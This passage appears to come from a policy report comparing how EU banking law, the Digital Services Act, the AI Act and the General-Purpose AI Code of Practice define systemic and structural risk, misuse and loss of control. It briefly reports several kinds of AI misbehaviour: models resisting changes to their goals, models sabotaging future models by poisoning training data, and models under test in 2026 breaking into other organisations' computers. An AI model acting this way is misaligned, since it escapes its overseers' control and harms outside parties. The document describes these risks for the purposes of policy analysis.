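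A RAND spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions of the order, and RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. According to the Senate letter, Matheny had acknowledged, days before the president signed the order, that RAND was helping to draft it. RAND could have helped without Matheny having a role if his staff did the work. RAND also maintains that its funders do not influence its recommendations. Still, written drafts from outside experts are much stronger evidence that they shaped a text than a shared phrase or a shared donor. No comparable evidence has come to light for the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration or recital 110.

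## Is "systemic risk" in EU law the same as structural risk?

The two terms overlap but differ in meaning. EU law uses "systemic risk" in at least three senses. In banking law it is the danger that a whole financial system breaks down. In the rules for online platforms it is harm to society from services with a very large audience, and in the AI Act it is danger from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Structural risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it in 2019, includes the pressure that competition puts on the people who build AI, which none of the three EU senses covers.

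### Banks that fail together

Economists developed the idea of systemic risk from events such as the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks caused others to fail. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces its entry into policy to the Lamfalussy report of 1990, a central bank study of how banks settle payments with one another. In one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott later described systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to failures of single parts, and said the evidence for it is that most or all of the parts move together (quoted in Carey, *Regulating Uncertainty*, 2025).

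After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system as a whole. Its 2010 founding regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

A risk is systemic in this sense because trouble spreads, and *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA* (Broughton Micova and Calef, 2023) explains how. If one bank has lent to another and the borrower defaults, the lender loses money. If the lender instead withdraws its money, the borrower may run short of cash. Banks that have no dealings with each other can also get into trouble together, because they hold the same kind of asset and its price falls.

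Systemic risk in finance resembles structural risk in one way. A well-run bank can fail because of its position among other banks, and replacing its manager might not save it. But the financial definitions concern one particular system, whose failure supervisors can recognise.

### From banks to platforms

The term "systemic risk" came into the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 from finance. Broughton Micova and Calef searched the policy papers that led up to the law, starting with February 2020, and first found the term in the European Commission's proposal that December. The earlier papers discussed scale instead. They described large platforms as "public spaces" that shape what people read, and expressed concern about harm to democratic processes as well as to individual users.

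The DSA does not define systemic risk. Article 34 lists four areas that the largest services must assess: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and a group that includes public health, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. The wording is broad, for instance "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Whether the duty applies depends on a service's reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU for both platforms and search engines.

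Cascading failure, the core of the financial idea, mostly disappeared when the term moved from finance to the DSA. Broughton Micova and Calef concluded that the domino image does not seem to apply directly to digital markets. They also noted that the DSA does not address what would happen if a platform itself collapsed, which would be a main concern in banking. When Facebook and its sister services went down for nearly six hours in October 2021, many businesses lost touch with their customers, but Article 34 does not mention such a failure among the things to assess. There is also no agreed point at which public debate has "failed", whereas a bank has failed when it cannot pay its debts.

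### How the term reached the AI Act

The first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by use, and "high risk" was its main category. Developers of the underlying models had few duties beyond cooperating with their customers. The member states settled their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched. The European Parliament took longer, which gave it time to react. In June 2023 it proposed that developers of all foundation models (its name for general-purpose models) should identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

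"Systemic risk" became a separate category only in the political deal of 8 December 2023. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written weeks later, Kutterer (2024) shows how closely the new rules follow the DSA, with basic duties for every provider and heavier ones for a few. Kutterer thought that the rush to finish, the loud debate about existential risk, and the resemblance to the DSA's content rules had probably shaped the result. This explanation is an informed guess, since the negotiators had published no text and Kutterer worked from a leaked draft.

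Article 3(65) of the final Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build with it. This impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Since either is enough, even a model with few users can pose a systemic risk, though it apparently must have high-impact capabilities.

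High-impact capabilities, in turn, are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Kutterer called this set of definitions tautological. Under them, the dangers the Act covers are those specific to whatever the best models can do, which gives a company little help in identifying them.

### The compute threshold

The legislators made the test easier to apply by adding a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total (each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A provider may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

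The number came up late in the talks. Negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a research paper of July 2023, had suggested 10^26 as a simple sign that a model might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Kutterer could not tell whether that phrase meant the same as "high-impact capabilities", or how the lower number in the Act related to it.

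The threshold has probably not changed since. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU did amend the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), but mainly to deal with problems such as late technical standards. A copy of Article 51 in *AI Act Documents*, online in September 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

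Article 51 empowers the Commission to change the threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act, which amends the less essential parts of a law. Raising the threshold would take some models out of the category without making any of them safer. If it stays the same as training runs grow, it will cover more models that are nowhere near "the most advanced" and match the definition less closely.

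### Three cases

The table shows how the definitions differ by applying each one to three cases: a terrorist who uses a frontier model (one of the most advanced), developers who cut back on testing because they are racing each other, and many employers who screen applicants with the same small, biased model.

| Case | Banking law | DSA | AI Act, Article 3(65) | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
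| Terrorist with a frontier model | Only if the attack disrupts the financial system | Only if a very large platform plays a part | Yes | No, this is misuse |
| Race that erodes testing | No | No | Not the race itself, but dangerous models that come out of it | Yes |
| Many employers, one biased small model | No, though it resembles banks holding the same asset | Only if a very large platform runs the model | Probably not | Partly |

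The terrorist example best fits the AI Act's idea of systemic risk. A frontier model may help an attacker far more than an older model would, and recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this ordinary misuse, because stopping one person would prevent the harm. A central example of systemic risk in the AI Act is therefore the kind of case they contrasted with structural risk.

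A race between companies fits the idea of structural risk better than the Act's definition of systemic risk. Suppose two companies each drop a month of testing because the other might launch first. Article 3(65) starts from what a model can do, but the testing suffers here even if neither model has any unusual ability. The Act may still slow such a race. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it and to assess and reduce the risks, so a company cannot lawfully get ahead by skipping that work. But the legal definition gives nobody a reason to ask whether competition is making the tests worse.

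The employers are the hardest case to classify. Applicants whom the model marks down at one company will probably fail at the others too, which is close to Kaufman and Scott's account of systemic risk, in which parts move together. The risk is also structural in the sense that AI is changing the labour market without anyone intending harm. It may not be structural by the stricter test in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper, because repairing one model would remove the bias. After that repair, the employers would still all depend on one supplier, and its next fault would affect them all.

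A small model's bias is hardly "specific" to the most advanced capabilities, so Article 3(65) probably doesn't cover it. The Commission might still designate the model if its "impact" equals that of the leading models. One criterion is reach, which is presumed to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But Hacker and colleagues argue that a designated model must also meet the definition in Article 3(65). A model that can only sort job applications could not be designated anyway, because it is not a general-purpose model.

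The employers would still fall under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover recruitment tools. These rules will apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules deal with each system on its own, however many employers depend on it.

Of the five outcomes used for these comparisons, "systemic risk" in the AI Act counts as reinterpreted. The Act keeps the financial term but applies it to a model with dangerous abilities instead of a bank failure that spreads. Its definition leaves out the race between developers, which is half of what structural risk originally meant.

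### Is the definition too narrow?

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act locates systemic risk in the properties of one component, whereas decades of research on finance found it in the way parts of a system interact. They accept that the risk should be significant and able to spread, but call it a conceptual error to require that it be specific to the most advanced models.

Which risks count as systemic depends largely on how one reads "specific". If it means that less advanced models must not pose the same type of risk, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can already help with cyberattacks or disinformation. (Kutterer had already noted that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had appeared in smaller predecessors.) If it means only that advanced models must have the ability behind the risk, the ability to write text is enough, and large-scale discrimination and invented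 facts also count. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to adopt this broad reading, but they concede that the Act and the Commission's guidelines better fit a middle one, under which a risk is systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

The middle reading oddly excludes any danger that is equally severe in large and small models, however severe it is. Hacker and colleagues point to "nudification", in which image models well behind the frontier produce sexualised pictures of real people. The EU's Digital Omnibus has since prohibited AI systems intended to make such images without consent, as well as systems that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards, regardless of how capable the model is. This supports the claim that less capable models can do harm on a large scale, but it also shows that the EU can act on a harm without calling it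 systemic.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA, under which a platform keeps its duties for as long as it keeps its audience. They warn that a model could lose its systemic status when newer ones overtake it, even if people use it as much as before. This is less likely than they suggest, because the compute threshold does not rise automatically. Critics they cite, however, complain that the DSA's open list without a definition invites political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

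Instead of either law's approach, they propose looking for systemic risk at four levels: one widely used model, several models that fail in the same way, models built into platforms, and models built into institutions such as the police. The employers' shared model would fall under the first level. None of the four covers competition between developers, so even this much wider scheme would bring EU law closer only to the half of the structural view that concerns AI's effects on society.

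Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, compares the same two laws and finds that they may differ very little in practice. The AI Act's list of protected interests includes "society as a whole", which can cover almost anything, so the list is less closed than it looks. The Act's reference to the EU market may not set it apart from the DSA either, because both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate that market. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that manages its risks under the DSA can presume that it has also met the matching AI Act duties for a model built into its service, unless significant new risks emerge. Palumbo reads this as a sign that the legislators saw an overlap.

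The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Palumbo mostly compares what the laws protect, while Hacker and colleagues mostly compare whom they apply to. Palumbo accepts that the capability test is a significant difference between the regimes. Hacker and colleagues have the more useful answer for the rejected job applicants, because the number of interests the AI Act protects makes no difference if the model never enters the systemic-risk category.

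Carey argues that the term "systemic risk" has too little content to be either narrow or broad, and that legislators used it as a stand-in for their uncertainty about general-purpose AI. A model either belongs to the category or does not, and a figure such as 10^25 doesn't identify which harm to prevent. Carey also warns that a law can fix in place a scientific opinion that later changes, and gives an example from EU fisheries law. A rule on the mesh of nets was meant to let small fish escape, but experts later questioned whether catching the large ones was wise, since it left a poorer breeding stock.

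Carey argues that the companies have largely been left to fill the gap. They assess their own models and helped draft the Code of Practice, and Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure. This somewhat overstates their role. Academics and civil society groups also helped draft the Code, the European Commission supervises the companies, and its *AI Scientific Panel* of 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks. A deeper problem is that even a company that looks honestly may be unable to see a systemic risk. Broughton Micova and Calef made this point about platforms, arguing that only the authorities, who receive every firm's reports, could estimate how much of the whole system one firm's problems would affect.

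Carey also identifies a gap between models and the products built on them. The provider of a model has the duties concerning systemic risk. A company that builds a chatbot on that model may have only transparency duties, even though the model affects people only through such products.

### Why start from capability?

Timing is probably the best reason. A model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous even with one hostile user, so a test based on audience size, like the DSA's, might apply only after the damage is done. A developer can also work out how much compute it is using before the model is finished, while more careful measures of what the model can do have to wait until evaluators have something to test.

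A capability test also assigns the work to the companies that can do it most easily. Kutterer observed that the rules bind a small number of companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models. Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislator may legitimately use a threshold to spare small firms, draw a clear line and concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. They object to how the Act presents the threshold, arguing that a legislator can regulate only the largest models without implying that no other model poses a systemic risk. Separating the question of which models to regulate from the question of which pose a systemic risk would keep most of the threshold's benefits and stop companies from reading a limit on the law's scope as a finding about safety.

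None of this justifies a particular compute threshold from 2023. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Kutterer noted that small models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones. Carey points out that developers can also make a model more capable while staying under the threshold by using computing power when it answers questions instead of when they train it.

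### Thirteen kinds of systemic risk

While lawyers argued over how narrow the definition was, researchers used the same term for a very wide range of harms. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the wording of Article 3(65) and searched three academic databases for work on the subject. They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents, then 86 after a closer check.

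Uuk and colleagues drew up 13 categories of systemic risk from a rapid review of 86 papers: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Harms to non-humans include the creation of AI that can suffer. Uuk and colleagues describe systemic risks as mostly gradual and cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event. This is far from the term's use in finance, where it covers events such as bank runs.

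Some of that breadth comes from the method. The search terms included "structural risk", "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk", so a paper could enter the sample without using the legal term. A harm also did not have to be specific to the most advanced models to count. The 13 categories are therefore good evidence of the large-scale harms academics fear from AI, but not of what Article 3(65) covers. Palumbo cites the taxonomy as a sign that scholars treat the legal definition as open-ended. That describes the scholars fairly, but it does not settle how a court would read the word "specific". Uuk and colleagues call their list a first version and take no position on how plausible any of the risks are.

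They also separately listed 50 sources of risk, meaning causes and contributing factors, including "dangerous development races" and "algorithmic monoculture", the reliance of many users on the same model. A regulator who used only the 13 categories would still find the employers' bias, under discrimination, but would miss the shared dependence that spread it and the race that might have cut the testing short.

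## How did the EU's Code of Practice arrive at four required risks?

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk hardly helps a company decide which harms to look for, so the Code of Practice supplies a list. In November 2024 its drafters proposed six risks that every signatory would have to assess. By July 2025 four remained: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research had become part of loss of control, and large-scale discrimination had moved to a group of risks that each company judges for itself.

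### The drafters and the consultation

The final text is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), nine independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance. Their vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung. (A separate group wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright.)

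Several of the nine came from AI safety research. Bengio and Anderljung had co-written the May 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities. Anderljung was also first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Privitera had been lead writer of the international safety report that Bengio chaired.

An opening consultation received 427 submissions by September 2024. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in November and received 354 more. Respondents filled in the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), which said the final Code would reflect their views "as far as possible" while still implementing the law convincingly. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out in December and received 336 submissions by its 15 January deadline. Participants had until 30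 March to respond to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part in drafting the Code. The chairs met national governments and members of the European Parliament, and held workshops for model providers. The chairs' published summary of the process mentions no such workshops for civil society. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July.

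The chairs published short notes with the second and third drafts, explaining what they had changed and why. They mostly credited "stakeholders", so a reader can seldom tell whether a company or a campaign group asked for a change.

### From six risks to four

In the table, "required" means every signatory must treat the risk as systemic. "Must consider" means signatories must think about the risk but may conclude that it is not systemic in their case. "Optional" means signatories may largely decide whether to look at the risk.

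| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required | Required | No change of status |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required | No change of status |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required | No change of status |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required | Respondents found the original name clearer |
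| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | None |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Must consider | March: list limited to risks specific to advanced capabilities; other laws a better place |
| Privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider | None specific to privacy |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Open question | Must consider | Optional | Must consider | None specific to these images |
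| Reliance on a small number of models | Absent | Must consider | Absent | Absent | None |
| Human agency | Optional | Must consider | Absent | Absent | None |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Must consider | None |

The risks that stayed on the required list also changed in content. In the November draft, CBRN risk meant attacks with CBRN weapons. The March draft added accidents, and the July text covers dangerous materials as well as weapons. The November draft's phrase "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use" also has the comma after "development" that was in the White House text but not the G7's. Cyber offence narrowed slightly, from any risk related to offensive capabilities to large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

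The manipulation category was narrowed more. The November version included misinformation, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Knowledge can become more uniform without anyone trying to manipulate people, because millions of them ask the same few models. The July version defined the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must still consider the risk of false content, but the July version does not mention homogenised knowledge.

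The removal of automated AI research as a separate risk is the least noticed of the losses. In November the drafters were concerned that AI systems doing AI research could greatly increase the pace of development. In December they moved this risk under loss of oversight and added it to a separate list of capabilities, explaining that capabilities are not risks in themselves. That is probably why they merged it, though they never gave a reason. The July definition of loss of control mentions only models that create or improve AI autonomously. A laboratory whose staff used AI to work five times faster, but stayed firmly in charge of every model, would have come under the November risk and probably comes under none of the final four. This counts as narrowing, because the separate category was removed but its most alarming cases are still covered.

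In December the drafters also published the considerations they had used to choose the risks on the list. Some came from the AI Act's definition. Others concerned the kind of harm, such as whether it would arrive quickly or be hard to reverse. The practical considerations were whether major international texts, such as the Hiroshima code, recognised the risk, whether anyone had shown how to assess it, and whether a model provider could meaningfully do so. In March the drafters deleted the practical considerations because these might change over time and depend on each company's situation. However, every risk on the March list had already satisfied them.

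In a box in the December draft, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, suggested that the list might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines instead of the Code. It pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

### Why discrimination left the required list

In March 2025, the drafters gave two reasons for removing risks from the list. They had limited it to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and they considered some of the removed risks serious but better handled under other rules. They named the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest online "gatekeepers".

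Within the month, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected to both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the drafters had applied two tests where the Act has one. The rules already covered only the most advanced models, and the draft also required each risk to result from whatever makes a model advanced.

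That reading of the Act is open to dispute, because Article 3(65) itself uses the word "specific". CDT made a stronger argument when it accepted the drafters' test and argued that discrimination passes it. It cited research showing that larger models can become more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they get better at understanding the dialect. If this kind of bias grows with scale, it is specific to advanced models in much the same way as help with a cyberattack. Research on one dialect cannot show that discrimination in general grows with scale, but it is enough to make excluding discrimination altogether look premature.

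CDT also went through the other laws one at a time:

- Most of the AI Act's fundamental rights duties fall on AI systems, and a product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk. Even if it does, the maker of the product has to deal only with risks that it can reduce through its own design or information, which may exclude a bias that comes from the model.
- Data protection law applies to models case by case, and regulators were still working out how.
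- The DSA's risk assessments bind only very large platforms and search engines, so a model provider would have to run one as well.
- The DMA binds only designated gatekeepers and contains no fundamental rights assessment at all.

The last item is hard to answer, and it is odd that the drafters cited the DMA for this purpose. The AI Act's own high-risk rules would have given them a better case, because those rules would cover a biased hiring tool. But the Code then leaves discrimination to rules that will not apply until December 2027.

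CDT made one mistake. It wrote that the March draft omitted environmental risk altogether, when the environment is in fact on the optional list.

Companies had good reason to want fewer required risks, since each one brings its own tests, thresholds and paperwork. According to the March notes, the drafters made several concessions: they dropped a fixed six-monthly re-evaluation, let companies turn away outside evaluators who would not respect trade secrets, and stopped demanding graded risk levels for risks off the required list. But they gave a legal reason for leaving discrimination off that list, and the chairs appear to have believed it. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs urged the Commission to announce that it reads the systemic-risk duties as covering only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They also mentioned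 "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without giving details. Industry pressure may have been one of the trade-offs, but nothing the drafters published shows that it decided whether discrimination stayed on the list.

The final text moved partway back towards CDT's position. The March draft had signatories consider risks outside the required list "as appropriate", while the July text requires them to draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination and privacy. The drafters also added the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. But they kept the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities, which was CDT's main complaint. This weakens the Code's treatment of discrimination, because a signatory must consider it but can still decide that it is not a systemic risk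 and do nothing more under the Code.

### What a signatory must do

Appendix 1 of the chapter contains the final list, in four parts.

- Types of risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, the environment, economic security and concentration of power.
- Nature: three essential characteristics, taken from the Act, and six contributing ones, for instance that the risk grows with the model's reach, spreads quickly or sets off chain reactions.
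- Sources: 14 capabilities, ten propensities (what a model tends to do, such as discriminate or resist changes to its goals), and 13 "affordances" and other factors, such as access to tools, the number of users and the way the company releases the model.
- Specified risks: the four that every signatory must assess.

The drafters took much of their list of capabilities from safety research. Eight of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named in May 2023 have a clear counterpart in it, the exception being political strategy. The list includes deception and situational awareness, which were missing from the White House list of July 2023. The first draft used the term "situational awareness", which the final text replaces with "self-reasoning". Two of the paper's co-authors were among the drafters, so the known evidence of direct influence is stronger than for any of the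 four earlier texts.

Following the appendix, a company first lists risks of the five types that its model might pose, checks their characteristics and sources, and decides which are systemic. It then adds the four specified risks regardless of the result. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes this as a process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. The chapter requires somewhat less, with the full process before a model goes on the market and again under certain conditions, and lighter tests in between.

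From then on, the duties are nearly the same for every risk the company has identified. It has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. It may go ahead with the model only if it has judged the risk acceptable, with a safety margin.

The company sets its limits differently for the four specified risks than for other systemic risks. For each of the four, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers do not suit that risk. The drafters gave two examples of tiers in March. For cyber offence, a tier could be a model that completely automates attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's cyber organisation, at no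 more than the cost of human experts. For loss of control, it could be a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data.

These limits became looser over time. In December the drafters wanted companies to define an unacceptable tier for every risk they identified, but in March only for the risks on the required list. CDT welcomed the March version as red lines, though it wanted them for fundamental rights too. The July text no longer requires a company to label any tier unacceptable in advance. The company still has to justify its limits and stop if a risk exceeds them, but it has more room to argue about what counts as acceptable once a model is nearly ready to sell.

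A provider has the most freedom when it decides which risks beyond the four required ones are systemic. The provider of a frontier model that many employers use to screen job applicants, for example, has to consider discrimination. It could reason that older models were biased too, conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and stop there. Another provider could read the research on dialect prejudice and conclude the opposite. Each must describe how it identified its risks in a report to the AI Office, so the Office can at least question the first provider's answer. No provider can stop this early with CBRN risks, because even one that is sure its model lacks chemistry knowledge has to set risk tiers and run tests.

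### Structural risk in the appendix

The appendix covers part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by AI's effect on its surroundings. Concentration of power, which no earlier draft had included, was one of their concerns, since they counted monopolistic markets among AI's structural effects. Economic security could include job losses, although the appendix does not name the labour market. A provider must consider all of these risks but may then set them aside.

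Appendix 1 leaves out how outside conditions affect AI development. It does not mention competitive pressure between developers, and neither did the risk lists in the three drafts. A race between developers could easily worsen several of the sources it does list, such as weak infrastructure security, little human oversight or a hasty release strategy. The appendix treats these as facts about a model and its release, so a company has to record that its security is poor but has no reason to ask whether a rival's launch date contributed. The drafters could have drawn on the work of Uuk and colleagues, who had already listed such races as a source of systemic risk.

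The Code turns one listed source, the "offence-defence balance", into a factor in misuse by tying it to the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse the model. The term sounds structural because in international relations, where it comes from, it describes whether attacking is easier than defending, which is what matters in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's submarine example.

The first draft left room for structural risks. It asked companies to describe who was driving each risk: a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or "none", where no clear actor could be identified. The "none" option is close to the 2019 idea of a harm that would occur no matter which individual was replaced. The draft also treated gradual and sudden risks alike. In December the drafters replaced these neutral descriptions with features that count in favour of calling a risk systemic,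 including high speed and the power of a few actors or events to cause great damage. Structural risks tend to lack both of these features because they develop slowly and come from many people's ordinary decisions.

By March, the draft also no longer listed reliance on a small number of models, which the December version had named as a possible single point of failure. Employers who all screen applicants with one model have this kind of reliance. The Code still lists "compounding or cascading" harm, the old financial idea of trouble that spreads, as a contributing characteristic, but its examples no longer include the shared dependence that can start such a cascade.

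The best defence of these omissions is the practical consideration from December that a provider should be able to assess the risk. Shevlane and colleagues had set structural risk aside for much the same reason. A company can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack, but no test of the model can show how much the whole industry has cut back on testing. Still, the Code also calls for market analyses, expert interviews and forecasts, and a company could use any of them to examine its own competitive position.

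Rivals' conduct does affect a signatory's duties in one place. A model is exempt from the chapter's security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. It also means that a developer can release its competitors from the duty to protect their less capable models by publishing a powerful one.

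### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025, since updated) listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

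The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies assess the four risks, because the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs wrote it assuming there would be about five to 15 such providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and a team to follow developments in frontier AI, which nobody was assigned to do at the time.

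The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that follows it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance by other means, although under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Georgetown think tank CSET (2025) called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere as a minimum standard.

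The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code since August 2026. A month later, its page reported no investigations or fines. It described a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to ensure that companies apply the Code consistently. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has made no specific commitment on the four risks. It still has to assess systemic risks, and would have to persuade the Commission that its own list of risks is adequate.

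## Do misuse, accident and loss of control mean the same in law?

Misuse, accident and loss of control mostly do not mean the same in law as they do in AI safety. The EU's AI Act defines a kind of misuse that includes honest mistakes, and the Code of Practice defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, whatever the reason. The Act does not define an accident, because legislators divided that idea among rules on faulty systems, incident reports and compensation. These differences began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers and the European Commission had to work out which rules applied.

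### Misuse without bad intent

Most researchers use "misuse" to mean using AI to do harm on purpose. Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" without mentioning motives. It covers any use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from interaction with other systems. The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

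The term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from product safety law. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 defined it as using a machine in a way that its instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", a phrase repeated in recital 65 of the AI Act. For example, a manufacturer of power saws can predict that some workers will remove the guard to save time. The workers don't mean to hurt anyone, but the directive still requires the manufacturer to take their behaviour into account, and to design out the danger where possible before relying on warnings.

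The definition of foreseeable misuse covers both malice and error, because it depends on whether the provider could predict the behaviour. A fraudster's trick and an employee's shortcut both count if they are predictable, but an attack that nobody could reasonably have predicted does not, however malicious it is. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of normal use.

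Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, with instructions that a recruiter must read each application before rejecting it. A busy recruiter starts rejecting the bottom half unread. Researchers who define misuse as requiring an intention to harm would not call this misuse, but under the AI Act it is, and the provider has to plan for it. The legislators had this sort of behaviour in mind when they wrote in Article 14 that the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

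The opposite case is a chatbot that its makers sell to criminals for writing scam messages. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, gives FraudGPT and WormGPT as examples in *Risk without borders*, its analysis of how far the AI Act covers malicious use. Researchers would call a scam written with such a tool misuse, but the criminal is using the tool as its maker intended, so Article 3(13) does not apply. Criminal law still applies, and the Act's ban on harmful manipulative techniques may too.

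The two senses of misuse also place responsibility on different people. Product safety law makes the maker responsible for predictable misuse. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, OpenAI argued in a court case about self-harm that it was not responsible because the person's use of ChatGPT was "misuse" and "unforeseeable", among other things. Under that defence, misuse is the user's responsibility. The institute's complaint that "reasonably foreseeable" is vague is therefore serious, because companies and victims will argue over that phrase.

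The Act's definition of misuse covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and its duties fall on high-risk ones. For general-purpose models, recital 110 refers to "intentional misuse", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. The word "intentional" is necessary because misuse in the Act can also be a mistake. The Act therefore keeps the researchers' meaning for models but largely reinterprets misuse for high-risk systems, where the term still covers many malicious cases.

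### How much malicious use does the Act cover?

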